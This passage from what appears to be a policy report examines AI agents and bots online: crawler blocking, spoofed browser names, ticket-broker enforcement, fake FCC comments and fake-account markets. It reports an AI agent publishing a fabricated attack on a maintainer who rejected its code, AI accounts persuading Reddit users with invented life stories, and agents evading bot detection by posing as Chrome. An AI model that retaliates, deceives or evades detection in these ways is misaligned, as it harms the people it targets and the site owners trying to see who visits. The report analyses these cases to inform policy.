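Chen and colleagues conclude that declaring an agent puts companies with their own published addresses at little disadvantage and everyone else at a large one. This seems a little overstated, because an honest small operator wouldn't call its agent ChatGPT-User. It would use its own name and probably fare more like the unknown research bot. A developer who keeps a common tool's default name does much worse, though, since 23.1% of the popular sites refused "python-requests", the name of a widely used programming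 library. So a small operator does best by posing as Chrome, fairly well with an obscure name, and badly by honestly naming a well-known tool.

False names also distort traffic statistics such as Cloudflare's. Fortune (2026) points out that detection systems count traffic as automated only if it is labeled as automated or matches a known pattern. They therefore count an agent using a convincing browser as a person.

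Sites could reverse the incentive by offering agents more for proving their identity than they would get by posing as a browser. *Google lists six ways sites still block its AI agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes a guide that Google published on 17 November. In it, Google asks sites to check Google-Agent's name and IP address, and sometimes a cryptographic signature, and then let it skip CAPTCHAs and similar tests. Google also warns that limits on requests per IP address can stop honest requests, because many users share the same Google addresses. Skipping the tests is an advantage only if undeclared agents can't pass them as easily, and CAPTCHA experiments suggest that many soon will be able to.

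### Blocks on automated browsers

Some software sends no name identifying it as AI but still leaves signs that a program is controlling the browser. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited the homepages of 10,000 popular sites with automated versions of Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome. They ran each browser both with a window and without one ("headless"). Headless Chromium was blocked on 15.2% of sites, and the other three setups were each blocked on about 7%.

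The team attributed 82% of the blocked sites to bot detection and the rest to causes such as geographic restrictions or faulty servers. A site's provider affected blocking far more than its popularity did. Of the sites on Cloudflare's network, 37% blocked at least one of the four browsers, compared with 26% on Akamai's, 16% on Amazon's and 5% on Google's. Cloudflare turns bot detection on by default for its free customers, so many site owners may never have decided to block anyone.

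Changing a name also got past most of these blocks. Headless Chromium includes the word "HeadlessChrome" in the information it sends with each request. The team revisited 798 sites that had blocked only headless Chromium, this time making it send the same information as ordinary Chromium. Of the 784 sites that responded, 75% let it in. The others presumably relied on signs that are harder to fake.

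Sites could easily become stricter. The researchers found that 46% of the sites they could examine already checked for traces that only automated browsers leave, far more than the share that blocked any visitors. They also cite a 2020 study in which 2.9% of 10,000 popular sites blocked headless Chromium. That suggests blocking has increased a lot, although the two studies used different site lists and methods. All the 2026 visits came from one German data centre, and sites may well be more lenient with a home connection.

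### Cloudflare's default block on pages with ads

On 15 September 2026, Cloudflare began blocking training crawlers and AI agents by default on pages with ads, while still allowing search crawlers. Lacsina, in *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today*, reports that the default covers new domains and existing free customers who hadn't chosen their own settings. Site owners can change the default. Lee and Becker explain that an ad signals that the owner wanted a person to see the page.

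The default therefore depends on how a page earns money rather than on what an agent could do there. It blocks a cook's agent from a recipe site with ads but doesn't protect a shop's checkout page, which usually has no ads. This makes sense for publishers, but ranking restrictions by harm would give nearly the opposite order.

The block on agents doesn't seem to have reached most small sites at first. In Chen and colleagues' October sample of less popular sites, 25% of those behind Cloudflare blocked GPTBot but only 9% blocked ChatGPT-User. This may be because many of these sites carry no ads, or because their owners changed the setting.

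Cloudflare had originally planned to treat a crawler with several purposes according to the strictest rule a site set for any of them. A site that blocked training would therefore also have blocked Googlebot and risked disappearing from Google's search results. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block training and less than 1% block search, so most of the affected sites would have blocked a search crawler they wanted to allow.

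Cloudflare now turns a block on training into a robots.txt rule for these mixed crawlers. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, reports that Google and Apple honour such opt-outs and that Microsoft's Bing plans to do so from early 2027. Cloudflare has therefore replaced a planned block with a request for some of the largest crawlers on the web. That may work well enough for these companies, which are easy to identify and would lose trust if they broke a promise, but it would do nothing to stop an anonymous scraper.

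### Payment for access

A site can also charge crawlers instead of refusing them outright. It answers a request with the web's standard code for "payment required" and a price, and the crawler either pays or leaves. In Chen and colleagues' test, 3.9% of the refusals of requests made under AI names were demands for payment.

Charging a fee is attractive because the site doesn't need to know what the visitor wants. At a hypothetical price of a fifth of a cent per page, an agent that reads ten pages for its user would pay two cents, and a crawler that collects ten million pages would pay $20,000. Cloudflare argues that a recipe site that never profited from ads could profit from such small charges.

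Cloudflare launched a system for charging crawlers in the summer of 2025, but few crawler operators seem to be paying so far, and The Decoder reports that the system has not been widely adopted. *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026) describes a newer plan to pay publishers when an AI answer draws on their content. This would match payment more closely to the content's value, but someone would have to work out which pages an answer drew on, and the AI company is in the best position to know.

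A crawler that poses as a human reader pays nothing under either scheme, so fees strengthen the incentive to disguise crawlers unless sites get better at detecting the disguise. Fees also apply to people who scrape for no profit, such as a university group, which is unlikely to have $20,000 to scrape ten million pages.

### Costs to research, archives and disabled readers

Researchers who study tracking, prices or security on the web use the same automated browsers as scrapers. Gundelach and colleagues reviewed 81 such studies from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83% didn't discuss blocking, while only 5% reported how often it happened. If a site blocks the researcher's browser, its trackers don't appear in the results. They cite earlier work showing that automated visits miss up to 45% of the sites that fingerprint real visitors' browsers. Privacy regulators who rely on such studies may therefore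 underestimate how common tracking is.

Archives have a similar problem. Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that publishes copies of much of the web, used by both academics and AI companies. About 25% of popular sites refused Chen and colleagues' imitation of its crawler, CCBot. Sites may refuse the real crawler less often, but those that want to keep their pages out of AI training have good reason to block it, and then historians lose the pages too. An archive that is wrongly blocked can't go back and copy the old version of a page once it has changed, whereas a shopper whose agent is blocked can usually open the page in person.

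Restrictions on agents can also affect disabled people. Google's list of fetchers that act for users includes both Google-Agent and Read Aloud, which fetches a page and turns it into speech. A site that refused every fetcher on the list would block both. Neither research team tested assistive tools, so their results don't show how often this happens. A site could allow such tools by name, but a scraper could then use the same name unless the site also checked the IP address.

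### Public pages and data behind a login

Neither team logged in anywhere, so their figures apply only to public pages. Behind a login, a site has more to protect, such as members' messages and contact details, but it can also protect it better. It can detect that one account has opened 5,000 profiles in an hour, slow that account down and eventually close it. A false name in the user agent line doesn't matter much there, because the limit applies to the account.

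Such a limit would also do little harm to honest users. An agent that logs in to fetch its user's electricity bill reads one person's records with that person's permission, while an agent that copies a professional network's membership reads the records of thousands of people who never agreed to it. Whether a person or an agent was using the account, a cap on how many other people's records it could open would stop most of the copying and still allow the bill to be fetched. Like a cap on bookings, though, it would be only as effective as the limit on new accounts, because a scraper could otherwise spread the copying across many accounts.

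Courts have often treated data behind a login differently from public pages, though not always consistently. But some public pages also contain personal details, such as home addresses in planning applications. Blocking agents by name wouldn't protect those addresses from a scraper that identifies itself as Chrome. The council publishing them could protect them better by removing them from the public version, or by showing them only to people who ask for a particular application.

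## What enforcement records show about booking and ticket bots

Booking a table takes it away from someone else, unlike reading a public page. Bookings also differ from ordinary purchases, such as a toaster that the user can return and the shop has plenty of. If an agent takes the last four seats at a concert, four other people miss out and never learn who took them. They can't ask for a chargeback because they haven't paid anything.

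### What a released table is worth

Suppose three restaurants have 20 tables each on a Friday, and 20 people ask their agents for a table. Each agent reserves a table at all three restaurants, so all 60 tables are taken and the restaurants turn away 40 other parties. On Friday afternoon, the agents cancel the 40 tables that their users don't want. The restaurants fill ten of them, and 30 stay empty. If each empty table costs the restaurant $50 in profit, and each missed dinner was worth $20 to the party turned away, the total loss is $2,100, or $52.50 for each of the 40 surplus reservations.

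If the agents had cancelled on Wednesday, the restaurants might have filled 36 of the 40 tables, and the loss would have been $280, or $7 per surplus reservation. In the gate formula, L is $70 either way, but r falls from 0.9 to 0.25 in two days. These numbers are invented, but the effect of timing is real, because a late cancellation frees the table after some people who would have booked it have made other plans.

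No agent in this example took more than one table at any restaurant, so a limit per customer would not have helped. Shops can have the same problem with online baskets. DataDome's *How "Buy For Me" AI Agents Are Locking Up Inventory* describes agents that put scarce stock in baskets at several shops while their users decide, so other customers see "out of stock". DataDome sells bot protection, and it offers scenarios without measuring how often they happen.

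Buying tickets for resale causes a different kind of harm. The seat usually gets filled, but by someone who paid more for it. If a fan pays a broker $200 for a $75 ticket, $125 moves from the fan to the broker. People can reasonably disagree about how much of that $125 to count as harm, but a fan who couldn't afford $200 has clearly lost something, and whatever the broker spent on beating other buyers to the ticket is wasted.

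### What the BOTS Act bans

Most of the public evidence on booking abuse comes from American ticketing cases. The U.S. Congress enacted the *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*, or BOTS Act, in December of that year. Its main provision bans anyone, whether or not they use software, from bypassing a security measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted ticket limits or its rules on the order of purchase. The Act also bans people from selling tickets obtained this way if they took part in the evasion, could have controlled it, or "knew or should have known" about it. It covers only public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, so it doesn't apply to restaurant tables, flights or visa appointments.

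The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces the Act. State attorneys general and other state consumer protection officers can also sue, according to the text in FindLaw's *Unfair and deceptive acts and practices*. The National Law Review gives the maximum fine as $53,088 per violation.

The first federal cases came in January 2021, more than four years after the Act passed. By December 2024 they were still the only ones, US Senator Blumenthal complained in a letter to the FTC (Blumenthal, 2024).

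One reason for the delay is that ticket sellers seldom told the FTC about attacks. The Record's *Senators slam Ticketmaster for reporting just one bot case to FTC* covers a Senate hearing in January 2023, two months after Ticketmaster blamed bots for the breakdown of its Taylor Swift sale. Joe Berchtold, the president of Ticketmaster's parent company, Live Nation, confirmed that it had reported one bot incident since 2019. He criticised the FTC for failing to enforce the ban on selling tickets that bots had obtained, and wanted companies to be able to sue under the Act themselves. A bill described in *Luján, Blackburn Introduce Update To BOTS Act To Help FTC Combat Bots*, from Senator Luján's office, would require online ticket sellers to report successful attacks.

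Such cases are also hard to investigate. Security specialists told The Record that attackers often work from abroad and rent their bots. Jason Kent of Cequence Security, which sells bot defences, said the company could open hundreds of cases a month but that the FTC wasn't set up to handle that many.

### What the brokers paid

The 2021 cases concerned three New York ticket brokers that together bought more than 150,000 tickets. According to the Department of Justice, they opened Ticketmaster accounts in the names of relatives, friends and invented people, paid with hundreds of credit cards, hid their IP addresses and used bots to pass tests meant to keep out software. In at least one case, according to the department's complaint, the defendants had already promised in an earlier settlement not to use ticket bots in New York.

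All three brokers settled, as did Elite Events, a Georgia broker that the FTC sued in July 2026. Each settlement order suspends most of the penalty once the broker pays a much smaller sum.

| Broker | Penalty ordered | Sum to pay | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just In Time Tickets (2021) | $11.2 million | $1.64 million | 15% |
| Concert Specials (2021) | $16.0 million | $1.57 million | 10% |
| Cartisim (2021) | $4.4 million | $0.50 million | 11% |
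| Elite Events (2026) | Over $10.7 million | $0.30 million | 3% |

The FTC attributed the 2021 reductions to the brokers' inability to pay and gave the same reason for Elite Events. Higher maximum fines would therefore not help here. At the maximum of $53,088 each, about 200 violations would already justify the whole $10.7 million.

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that Elite Events made over $3.5 million in profit on 86,869 tickets to events where it had exceeded the ticket limit. That is about $40 a ticket, compared with a settlement payment of about $3.45 a ticket. A broker who expected those terms would have broken the rules even if certain of being caught. Shavell's model of liability predicts this problem when injurers can't pay. The settlement also permanently bans the owners from using multiple accounts to get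 around ticket limits, and they will owe the full penalty if they lied about their finances. But one group of New York brokers had apparently broken a similar promise before.

### Purchase limits that bind accounts

In August 2025, the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker. The FTC says the company bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in just over a year for nearly $57 million. In October 2026, the federal government sued a much larger broker, REPS & Co. of San Diego. *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* (Giacomazzo, 2026) reports that REPS allegedly bought over 18.5 million tickets since 2022 for more than $1.3 billion, and made at least $120.8 million on high-demand shows. Neither case had produced a finding of liability when it was announced, and the figures below are the government's allegations.

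| Broker and concert | Accounts | Tickets | Tickets per account | Posted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key Investment Group, Taylor Swift | 49 | 273 | 5.6 | 6 |
| Elite Events, Benson Boone | 55 | 327 | 5.9 | 6 |
| Elite Events, Tate McRae | 55 | 409 | 7.4 | 4–8 |
| REPS, Beyoncé | About 1,300 | 7,624 | 5.9 | 4–8 |

The brokers' accounts averaged no more tickets than the highest posted limit at all four concerts. The limit may well have worked on each account as Ticketmaster intended, while the brokers opened more accounts.

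REPS made about $833,000 from the Beyoncé concert, or roughly $640 per account. To remove that profit, a sign-up check would have to cost the broker at least $640 for each extra account, and more if the broker could use the account again for the next concert. Passing a CAPTCHA costs far too little to remove it. Codes sent to a phone are better but still weak, because Key Investment Group allegedly used SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards at once, to receive codes for thousands of accounts.

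People did much of this buying, and even perfect bot detection would have let them through. Elite Events had hundreds of workers, many abroad, whom it called "pullers". In one email, an owner told more than fifty of them to "buy all we can" for a Tate McRae concert, and to use a new account, card and email address if they had already bought tickets to it. REPS allegedly hired workers in the Philippines and gave them a troubleshooting guide called the "Error Bible".

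Key Investment Group uses the same fact in its defence. According to PYMNTS, the company says that it never used bots and that the FTC has turned a law against malicious software "into a weapon against legitimate businesses and consumers". The Act's wording seems to favour the FTC, because it bans evading security measures without specifying a method. That is also the more useful rule for AI agents, because a broker that replaced its pullers with agents would be breaking the same law in the same way, and no court would need to decide whether a person or an agent had made each purchase.

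### Whether a ticket seller can be liable for its bots

The FTC and seven states sued Live Nation and Ticketmaster in September 2025. According to the FTC, an internal company review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 Ticketmaster accounts and held 246,407 tickets. The plaintiffs allege that Ticketmaster knew brokers were exceeding its ticket limits and earned further fees when those brokers resold the tickets on its site. They also allege that Ticketmaster gave brokers software called TradeDesk, which gathers tickets from many accounts in one place, and that in 2021 it decided not to have an outside firm verify buyers' identities because this would be "too effective".

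On 28 September 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. The judge found the allegations about purchase limits sufficient for the case to proceed, but did not decide whether they were true (Sanchez, 2026, *Ticketmaster Faces Legal Challenge from FTC and Florida Over Ticket Pricing*). The companies must now hand over internal records (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). Ticketmaster said the suit was misguided and would fail.

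Live Nation filed its formal answer in October. According to Houghton (2026) in *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*, the company argues that Congress wrote the Act to protect ticket sellers, and that the FTC's earlier cases treated Ticketmaster as the party whose defences brokers had evaded. It says it has spent more than $1 billion since 2010 on fighting ticket scalping, and blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025. It also argues that because the Act applies only where a seller has controls to evade, a seller with no ticket limits or defences would face no liability. Some sellers may therefore decide not to have controls if courts punish those whose controls fail.

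The paradox is a flaw in the Act, but a less serious one if liability requires knowledge. The FTC alleges that Ticketmaster knew about the evasion and profited from it, which goes well beyond failing to catch a clever broker. The phrase "should have known" is looser, and a court could read it broadly enough to make Live Nation's warning come true. The number of blocked attempts is weak evidence either way because it doesn't include the attempts that succeeded.

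There is also a practical case for making the seller responsible. Ticketmaster can probably prevent bot purchases at the lowest cost, which makes it what Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider", because it can see which accounts share a card, an address or a TradeDesk login. Unlike Elite Events, it can also pay a penalty. A similar rule for AI agents would make booking platforms partly responsible, since they can see patterns across thousands of reservations that a single restaurant can't.

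### What the case records leave out

Enforcement records count the people authorities pursued, so they are a bad measure of how much abuse occurs. The absence of cases from 2017 to 2020 doesn't mean that bots weren't buying concert tickets, nor does the cluster of suits since August 2025 show that abuse suddenly rose. Those suits came after President Trump ordered the FTC in March 2025 to enforce the BOTS Act rigorously. Relix's *FTC Targets Secondary Ticketing Industry for BOTS Act Violations* recounts Key Investment Group's claim that the FTC had been investigating it since December 2023 and sent it a draft complaint minutes after the order.

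The defendants probably aren't typical either. They are American companies with named owners and bank accounts, and Elite Events' owners had boasted about their business in a CBS documentary. A small operator abroad that rents its bots by the week probably wouldn't appear in these records, and neither would a fan who uses six accounts to get tickets for friends.

The alleged conduct mostly dates from 2022 to 2025, and the cases center on account farms and hired workers, so they give no direct evidence about the AI agents of late 2026. They do give a fair idea of how much money people can make by evading a limit, which is unlikely to depend much on the tool they use.

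Holding reservations without using them leaves even less of an enforcement record. A buyer may complain about a ticket resold at three times its price, but an agent that holds a table and cancels it on Friday afternoon has broken no law in most places. Measuring this harm would require comparing booking platforms' own logs of reservations, cancellations and empty tables.

### Restaurant tables, flights and official appointments

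New York State enacted the Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act in December 2024, and it took effect in February 2025. The law bars outside services from listing or selling a restaurant's reservations without the restaurant's written agreement, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. It applies to marketplaces, which are easy to find because they have to advertise, whereas the BOTS Act mainly covers buyers who evade controls. New York's law doesn't cover the agents in the earlier example, because nobody sold their spare tables. It also doesn't require anyone to count resold tables or no-shows, so its effect is hard to judge.

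Airlines print a passenger's name on each ticket and check it against identity documents, which leaves little room for scalping, but someone can still hold seats. For flights booked at least a week ahead, US rules require airlines either to hold a reservation for 24 hours without payment or to allow a full refund within 24 hours. Holding 100 seats at $300 each costs nothing under the first option but ties up $30,000 for a day under the second. An airline can therefore make idle holding expensive without refusing agents altogether, as Delta does.

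Official appointments are often scarcer than flights. Britain's National Audit Office reported in December 2025 that learner drivers waited an average of 22 weeks for a driving test, and that resellers charged up to £500 for a slot with an official weekday price of £62. Resellers could book a test with one learner's details and later swap in another's. In November 2025, the government announced that only learners themselves would be able to book, starting in spring 2026. That should reduce resale, but it can't shorten the average wait by much, because the shortage is mainly due to a lack of examiners.

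In March 2025, the US embassy in India cancelled about 2,000 visa appointments that it said bots had made, and suspended the accounts used to book them. This is one of the few public figures on cancelled bot bookings, but it doesn't measure how many applicants got an earlier interview as a result.

### Gates that work without spotting software

Sites can use at least six gates against these abuses. All of them can treat people and agents alike.

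| Gate | What it makes harder | What it depends on | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase limit | Bulk buying | Accounts being scarce | Large groups must split up |
| Deposit | Idle holding | Keeping the money after a late cancellation | Money tied up, or lost through illness |
| Named ticket | Resale | Checks at the door and few name changes | Harder to pass a ticket to a friend |
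| First-come queue | Overloading the site | Stopping people from joining many times | Waiting, and losing to faster buyers |
| Lottery | Winning by speed | Accounts being scarce | Uncertainty about getting a place |
| Resale cap | Profit from resale | Policing resale sites | Fewer tickets for sale at the last minute |

Deposits suit restaurants well. If each table in the earlier example had required a $15 deposit, refundable until Wednesday night, keeping two spare tables until Friday would have cost a user $30. Most users would probably have told their agents to choose by Wednesday, and the loss per surplus reservation would have fallen towards $7. A deposit would not deter ticket brokers, who already pay the full price in advance and expect to resell at a profit.

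A first-come, first-served queue rewards speed, which favours software, and it can break down under load. In the Taylor Swift sale, Ticketmaster counted 3.5 billion requests, four times its previous peak. Berchtold said the bots failed to get any tickets but still forced the company to slow and pause the sale, which hurt fans.

A lottery removes the advantage of speed. Suppose a concert has 10,000 seats and a limit of four per account, 100,000 fans each have one account, and a broker has 1,000. In a first-come sale, a fast enough broker could take 4,000 seats. In a lottery with 2,500 winning accounts, the broker would win with about 25 accounts on average and get 99 seats. At REPS's alleged profit of about $109 per Beyoncé ticket, each account would earn the broker $436 in the first-come sale but only about $11 in the lottery. To cancel that profit, a sign-up check would have to add about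 $11 to the cost of each account, which is much more realistic than adding $436, although brokers with reusable accounts could spread the cost over many concerts.

Lotteries have drawbacks too. A fan willing to queue for six hours has the same chance as someone with a mild interest, and it's impractical for a restaurant to hold a draw for every Friday table. Lotteries make most sense for sales where demand far exceeds supply on the first day, or for releases of visa appointments.

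Named tickets go further, because a broker can't profit from a ticket that only its first buyer can use. The seller needs a way to take tickets back from people who fall ill, or it will punish honest buyers and leave seats empty. It also has to limit name changes, since an unlimited right to change the name is much the same as a right to resell, as the British driving tests showed. An agent can buy a named ticket for its user as easily as the user could.

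A resale cap reduces the same profit without requiring checks at the door. Shearer (2026), in *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events*, reports that Vermont and Washington DC recently capped resale at 10% above face value, and that Ireland, France, Italy, Japan and several other countries ban resale above face value. Elite Events bought its Tate McRae tickets for $50–75 and resold them for about $120–200. Under a 10% cap, it could have charged at most $7.50 more per ticket than it paid, and that markup would have had to cover workers, virtual cards and the resale site's fees.

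Shearer estimates that resale above face value costs American audiences $4.9 billion a year, and that they save $414 million when brokers sell at a loss. Shearer argues for a ban on such resale, but these figures don't show how much of the money a ban would save. Brokers might move to private sales, where buyers have less protection against fake tickets. Shearer thinks critics overstate this danger, because digital tickets are harder to forge and banks refund many victims of fraud. Shearer acknowledges that sellers have evaded earlier restrictions, and proposes making resale platforms liable for sales above face value. That seems the most enforceable version of the ban, because a few large sites handle much of the trade and can see every price.

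Resale caps and named tickets don't stop agents from holding restaurant tables and then abandoning them, and deposits don't stop scalping. A regulator could require table deposits and cap ticket resale this year, without waiting for a standard that identifies agents. Purchase limits and lotteries can also start now, but they will work much better once it is hard to open a thousand accounts.

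## What field cases show about automated publishing

Someone with a thousand accounts can also post a thousand reviews. Unlike a ticket broker, they don't have to buy anything first. The reviews use up readers' limited time and trust, even though the website always has room for more.

### Harm by volume and harm by content

Spam does harm mainly through its quantity. A single junk email or thin scientific paper wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, but thousands of them can leave honest authors waiting weeks for a moderator. A single false accusation, however, may be enough to make its target lose a job. One message signed with someone else's name, or one invented life story told to win an argument, can also do serious harm.

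A single fake review may send a diner to a bad restaurant, and a few dozen can move the restaurant's average rating. The economist Michael Luca estimated that an extra star on Yelp raised an independent restaurant's revenue by 5–9%. For a restaurant with $1 million in annual sales, that is $50,000–90,000 a year, enough to pay for many fake reviews.

Sites mostly deal with bad posts by taking them down. That stops new readers from seeing a post but does nothing about people who have already read, copied or acted on it. If four-fifths of a post's readers see it on the first day, a site that removes it on the second day can prevent at most a fifth of the harm.

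Even a correction doesn't fully undo a false belief. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. Early on, people read that a closet contained paint and gas cylinders, and later they read a correction that it was empty. Many still blamed the paint and gas when they explained the fire, although they remembered the correction. Most takedowns come with no correction, so readers never learn that anything was wrong.

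### Fake comments to the FCC

US agencies invite public comments before they change a rule. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging for faster access. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that state investigators found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

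| Source | Fake comments | Position on repeal | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign by Broadband for America, an industry group | Over 8.5 million | For | Mostly real people who had not agreed |
| A 19-year-old in California | Over 7.7 million | Against | Invented |
| A group that investigators could not identify | Over 1.6 million | Against | Many with foreign addresses |

An official who picked 100 comments at random would have found about 18 genuine ones.

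According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*, the group behind the industry campaign hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired a small advertising firm to find supporters. That firm claimed that 1.5 million people had agreed to send a comment, but none had. It had copied about 1.4 million of the names from stolen records dumped online, and most of the rest from an earlier FCC campaign. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud, though the organisers had ignored warning signs.

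The campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 49 cents per fake comment. Three of the contractors paid over $4.4 million in penalties for about 5.4 million comments, or about 81 cents each. Those penalties were probably large enough to make the work unprofitable, unlike the settlements with ticket brokers. But they came four years later, and the firm that copied the 1.4 million names was not among the three. Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* reports that contractors in the case had worked on more than 100 other campaigns, which produced another million fake comments and 3.5 million fake signatures.

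The fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome, since the FCC's leadership had proposed the repeal before any comments arrived. In its own documents, the campaign described its aim as giving the chairman "volume and intellectual cover". The fake comments did clearer harm by making it impossible to learn from the comments what the public thought, and by putting people's names in a federal record under opinions they might not hold.

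None of this required modern AI. An agent could now write millions of comments that all differ, which would make mass-produced comments much harder to spot.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich took nearly the opposite approach, posting relatively few comments, each meant to change one person's mind. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite objections and award a "delta" to anyone who shifts their view. The Decoder reports that the researchers' AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and earned 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%. The accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

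In one experiment, researchers posted about 15 comments a day on a forum, spread over several accounts. A few keen people could match that rate, so a cap on posts would not have stopped the experiment. The forum's moderators learned of it only when the researchers told them after it had finished.

PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* repeats the finding that the AI comments were "three to six times more persuasive" than human ones. The figure deserves some doubt because the researchers decided not to publish, so outsiders can't properly check which human comments they used for comparison. If these included many hasty one-line replies, a careful 200-word argument would have been more persuasive whoever wrote it. A person could also have invented a history of assault, as an AI account did. The experiment shows that AI accounts can persuade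 strangers with made-up testimony, but it is weak evidence of how much more persuasive they are than people who lie.

The dispute over the experiment was mostly about consent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but had warned the principal investigator. The university then promised an investigation, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). The moderators argued that the study was unnecessary because OpenAI had already studied persuasion with the forum's data without experimenting on its members. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers* describes how Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. By then, users had reported changing their minds 137 times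 after reading the comments.

### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a free plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human who can show that they understand any new code. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched the web for personal information and presented invented details as fact. The agent later posted an apology, but the original post stayed online.

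The operator eventually came forward anonymously. They had run the agent with OpenClaw on a virtual machine and switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent did. They had told it to blog often, and when it reported comments from other people, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. They left the agent running for six days afterwards and didn't explain why.

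Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent wrote the post without instruction, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* also urges caution, since people turned out to be behind many supposedly independent agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shambaugh argues that whether a human was behind the post makes little difference to the victim, which seems right. It matters more for choosing a restriction. Requiring the operator to approve each post might have stopped an attack nobody had read, but not one the operator wanted. This operator had also told the agent not to ask, so the hosting site would have needed to run the approval step, outside the operator's control.

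MJ Rathbun identified itself as an AI agent, so a rule requiring disclosure would have changed nothing. Shambaugh had no person to hold responsible. OpenClaw requires no registration, and no company could switch the agent off.

The effects spread well beyond the post. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that about a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent. The news site Ars Technica withdrew an article about the affair because it contained AI-fabricated quotes. Shambaugh worried that a future employer's AI might find the attack and report it as fact, but he asked GitHub, the code-hosting site where the agent had worked, not to delete the agent's account. Deleting it would have destroyed the public evidence of what had happened.

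### Email authentication

Email has a much longer history of automated abuse, and mail companies have measured what one of their gates achieved. Email's original design lets a sender put any address in the "From" line, so a criminal can write as your bank. Three standards address this:

1. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the network addresses that may send its mail.
2. With DKIM, the sender signs each message with a key tied to its domain, much as in Web Bot Auth.
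3. With DMARC, the owner states what receivers should do with mail that fails these checks. At least one check must also succeed for the same domain that the reader sees in the "From" line.

The email authentication standards SPF, DKIM and DMARC existed for years before most senders adopted them. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began to require all three from bulk senders. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* defined a bulk sender as anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. Bulk senders must also let recipients unsubscribe with one click and keep their spam rate below 0.3%.

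Google says unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, with 265 billion fewer in 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail sells email authentication, but a drop this large is plausible because a business that couldn't email Gmail users would lose many of its customers.

A drop in unauthenticated mail doesn't necessarily mean a drop in spam. Gmail was already blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, or about 5.5 trillion a year. Even if all 265 billion missing messages had been spam, they would equal only about 5% of that. A spammer can also buy a domain and authenticate it correctly. Authentication mainly stops senders from using another domain's reputation and lets Google judge each domain on its own record.

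Google also enforced the rules gradually. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail slows mail that fails a check and returns a code that identifies the check. *Gmail's enforcement ramps up* (Lilley, 2025) reports that Google stepped up enforcement only from November 2025, with both temporary and permanent rejections. An honest company with a badly configured server therefore had well over a year to fix it. Websites could phase in signatures for agents in the same way, though few have Gmail's power over the people they deal with.

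### The price of a fake account

Most publishing sites rely on accounts rather than domains, so the price of a fake account largely determines how much a ban or a cap can achieve. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Kurt Thomas and colleagues tracked 27 sellers of fake Twitter accounts for ten months and found that a typical account cost about four cents. With the researchers' help, Twitter disabled 95% of the several million accounts they had traced to these sellers. About 90% of the accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards were already disabled, but two weeks later just over half were, because the sellers had started to restock.

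Requiring a phone number raises the market price of accounts, as long as phone numbers are scarce. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), from the same research group, examined 4,695 Google accounts bought from sellers and a random sample of 300,000 from Google. Sellers were getting around the check with free internet phone numbers and short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia, which lowered the market price by 30–40%.

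Google then penalised the phone companies whose numbers sellers used most, and the price returned to its earlier level. Thomas's slides show that in a batch of accounts bought after this crackdown, the sellers' favourite provider supplied 12% of the numbers, down from 80%, but some numbers came from internet phone services that the researchers had not seen before. Thomas recommends watching the black-market price as an early warning that a defence is failing. Any large platform could do this cheaply, and it measures enforceability more directly than counting blocked accounts.

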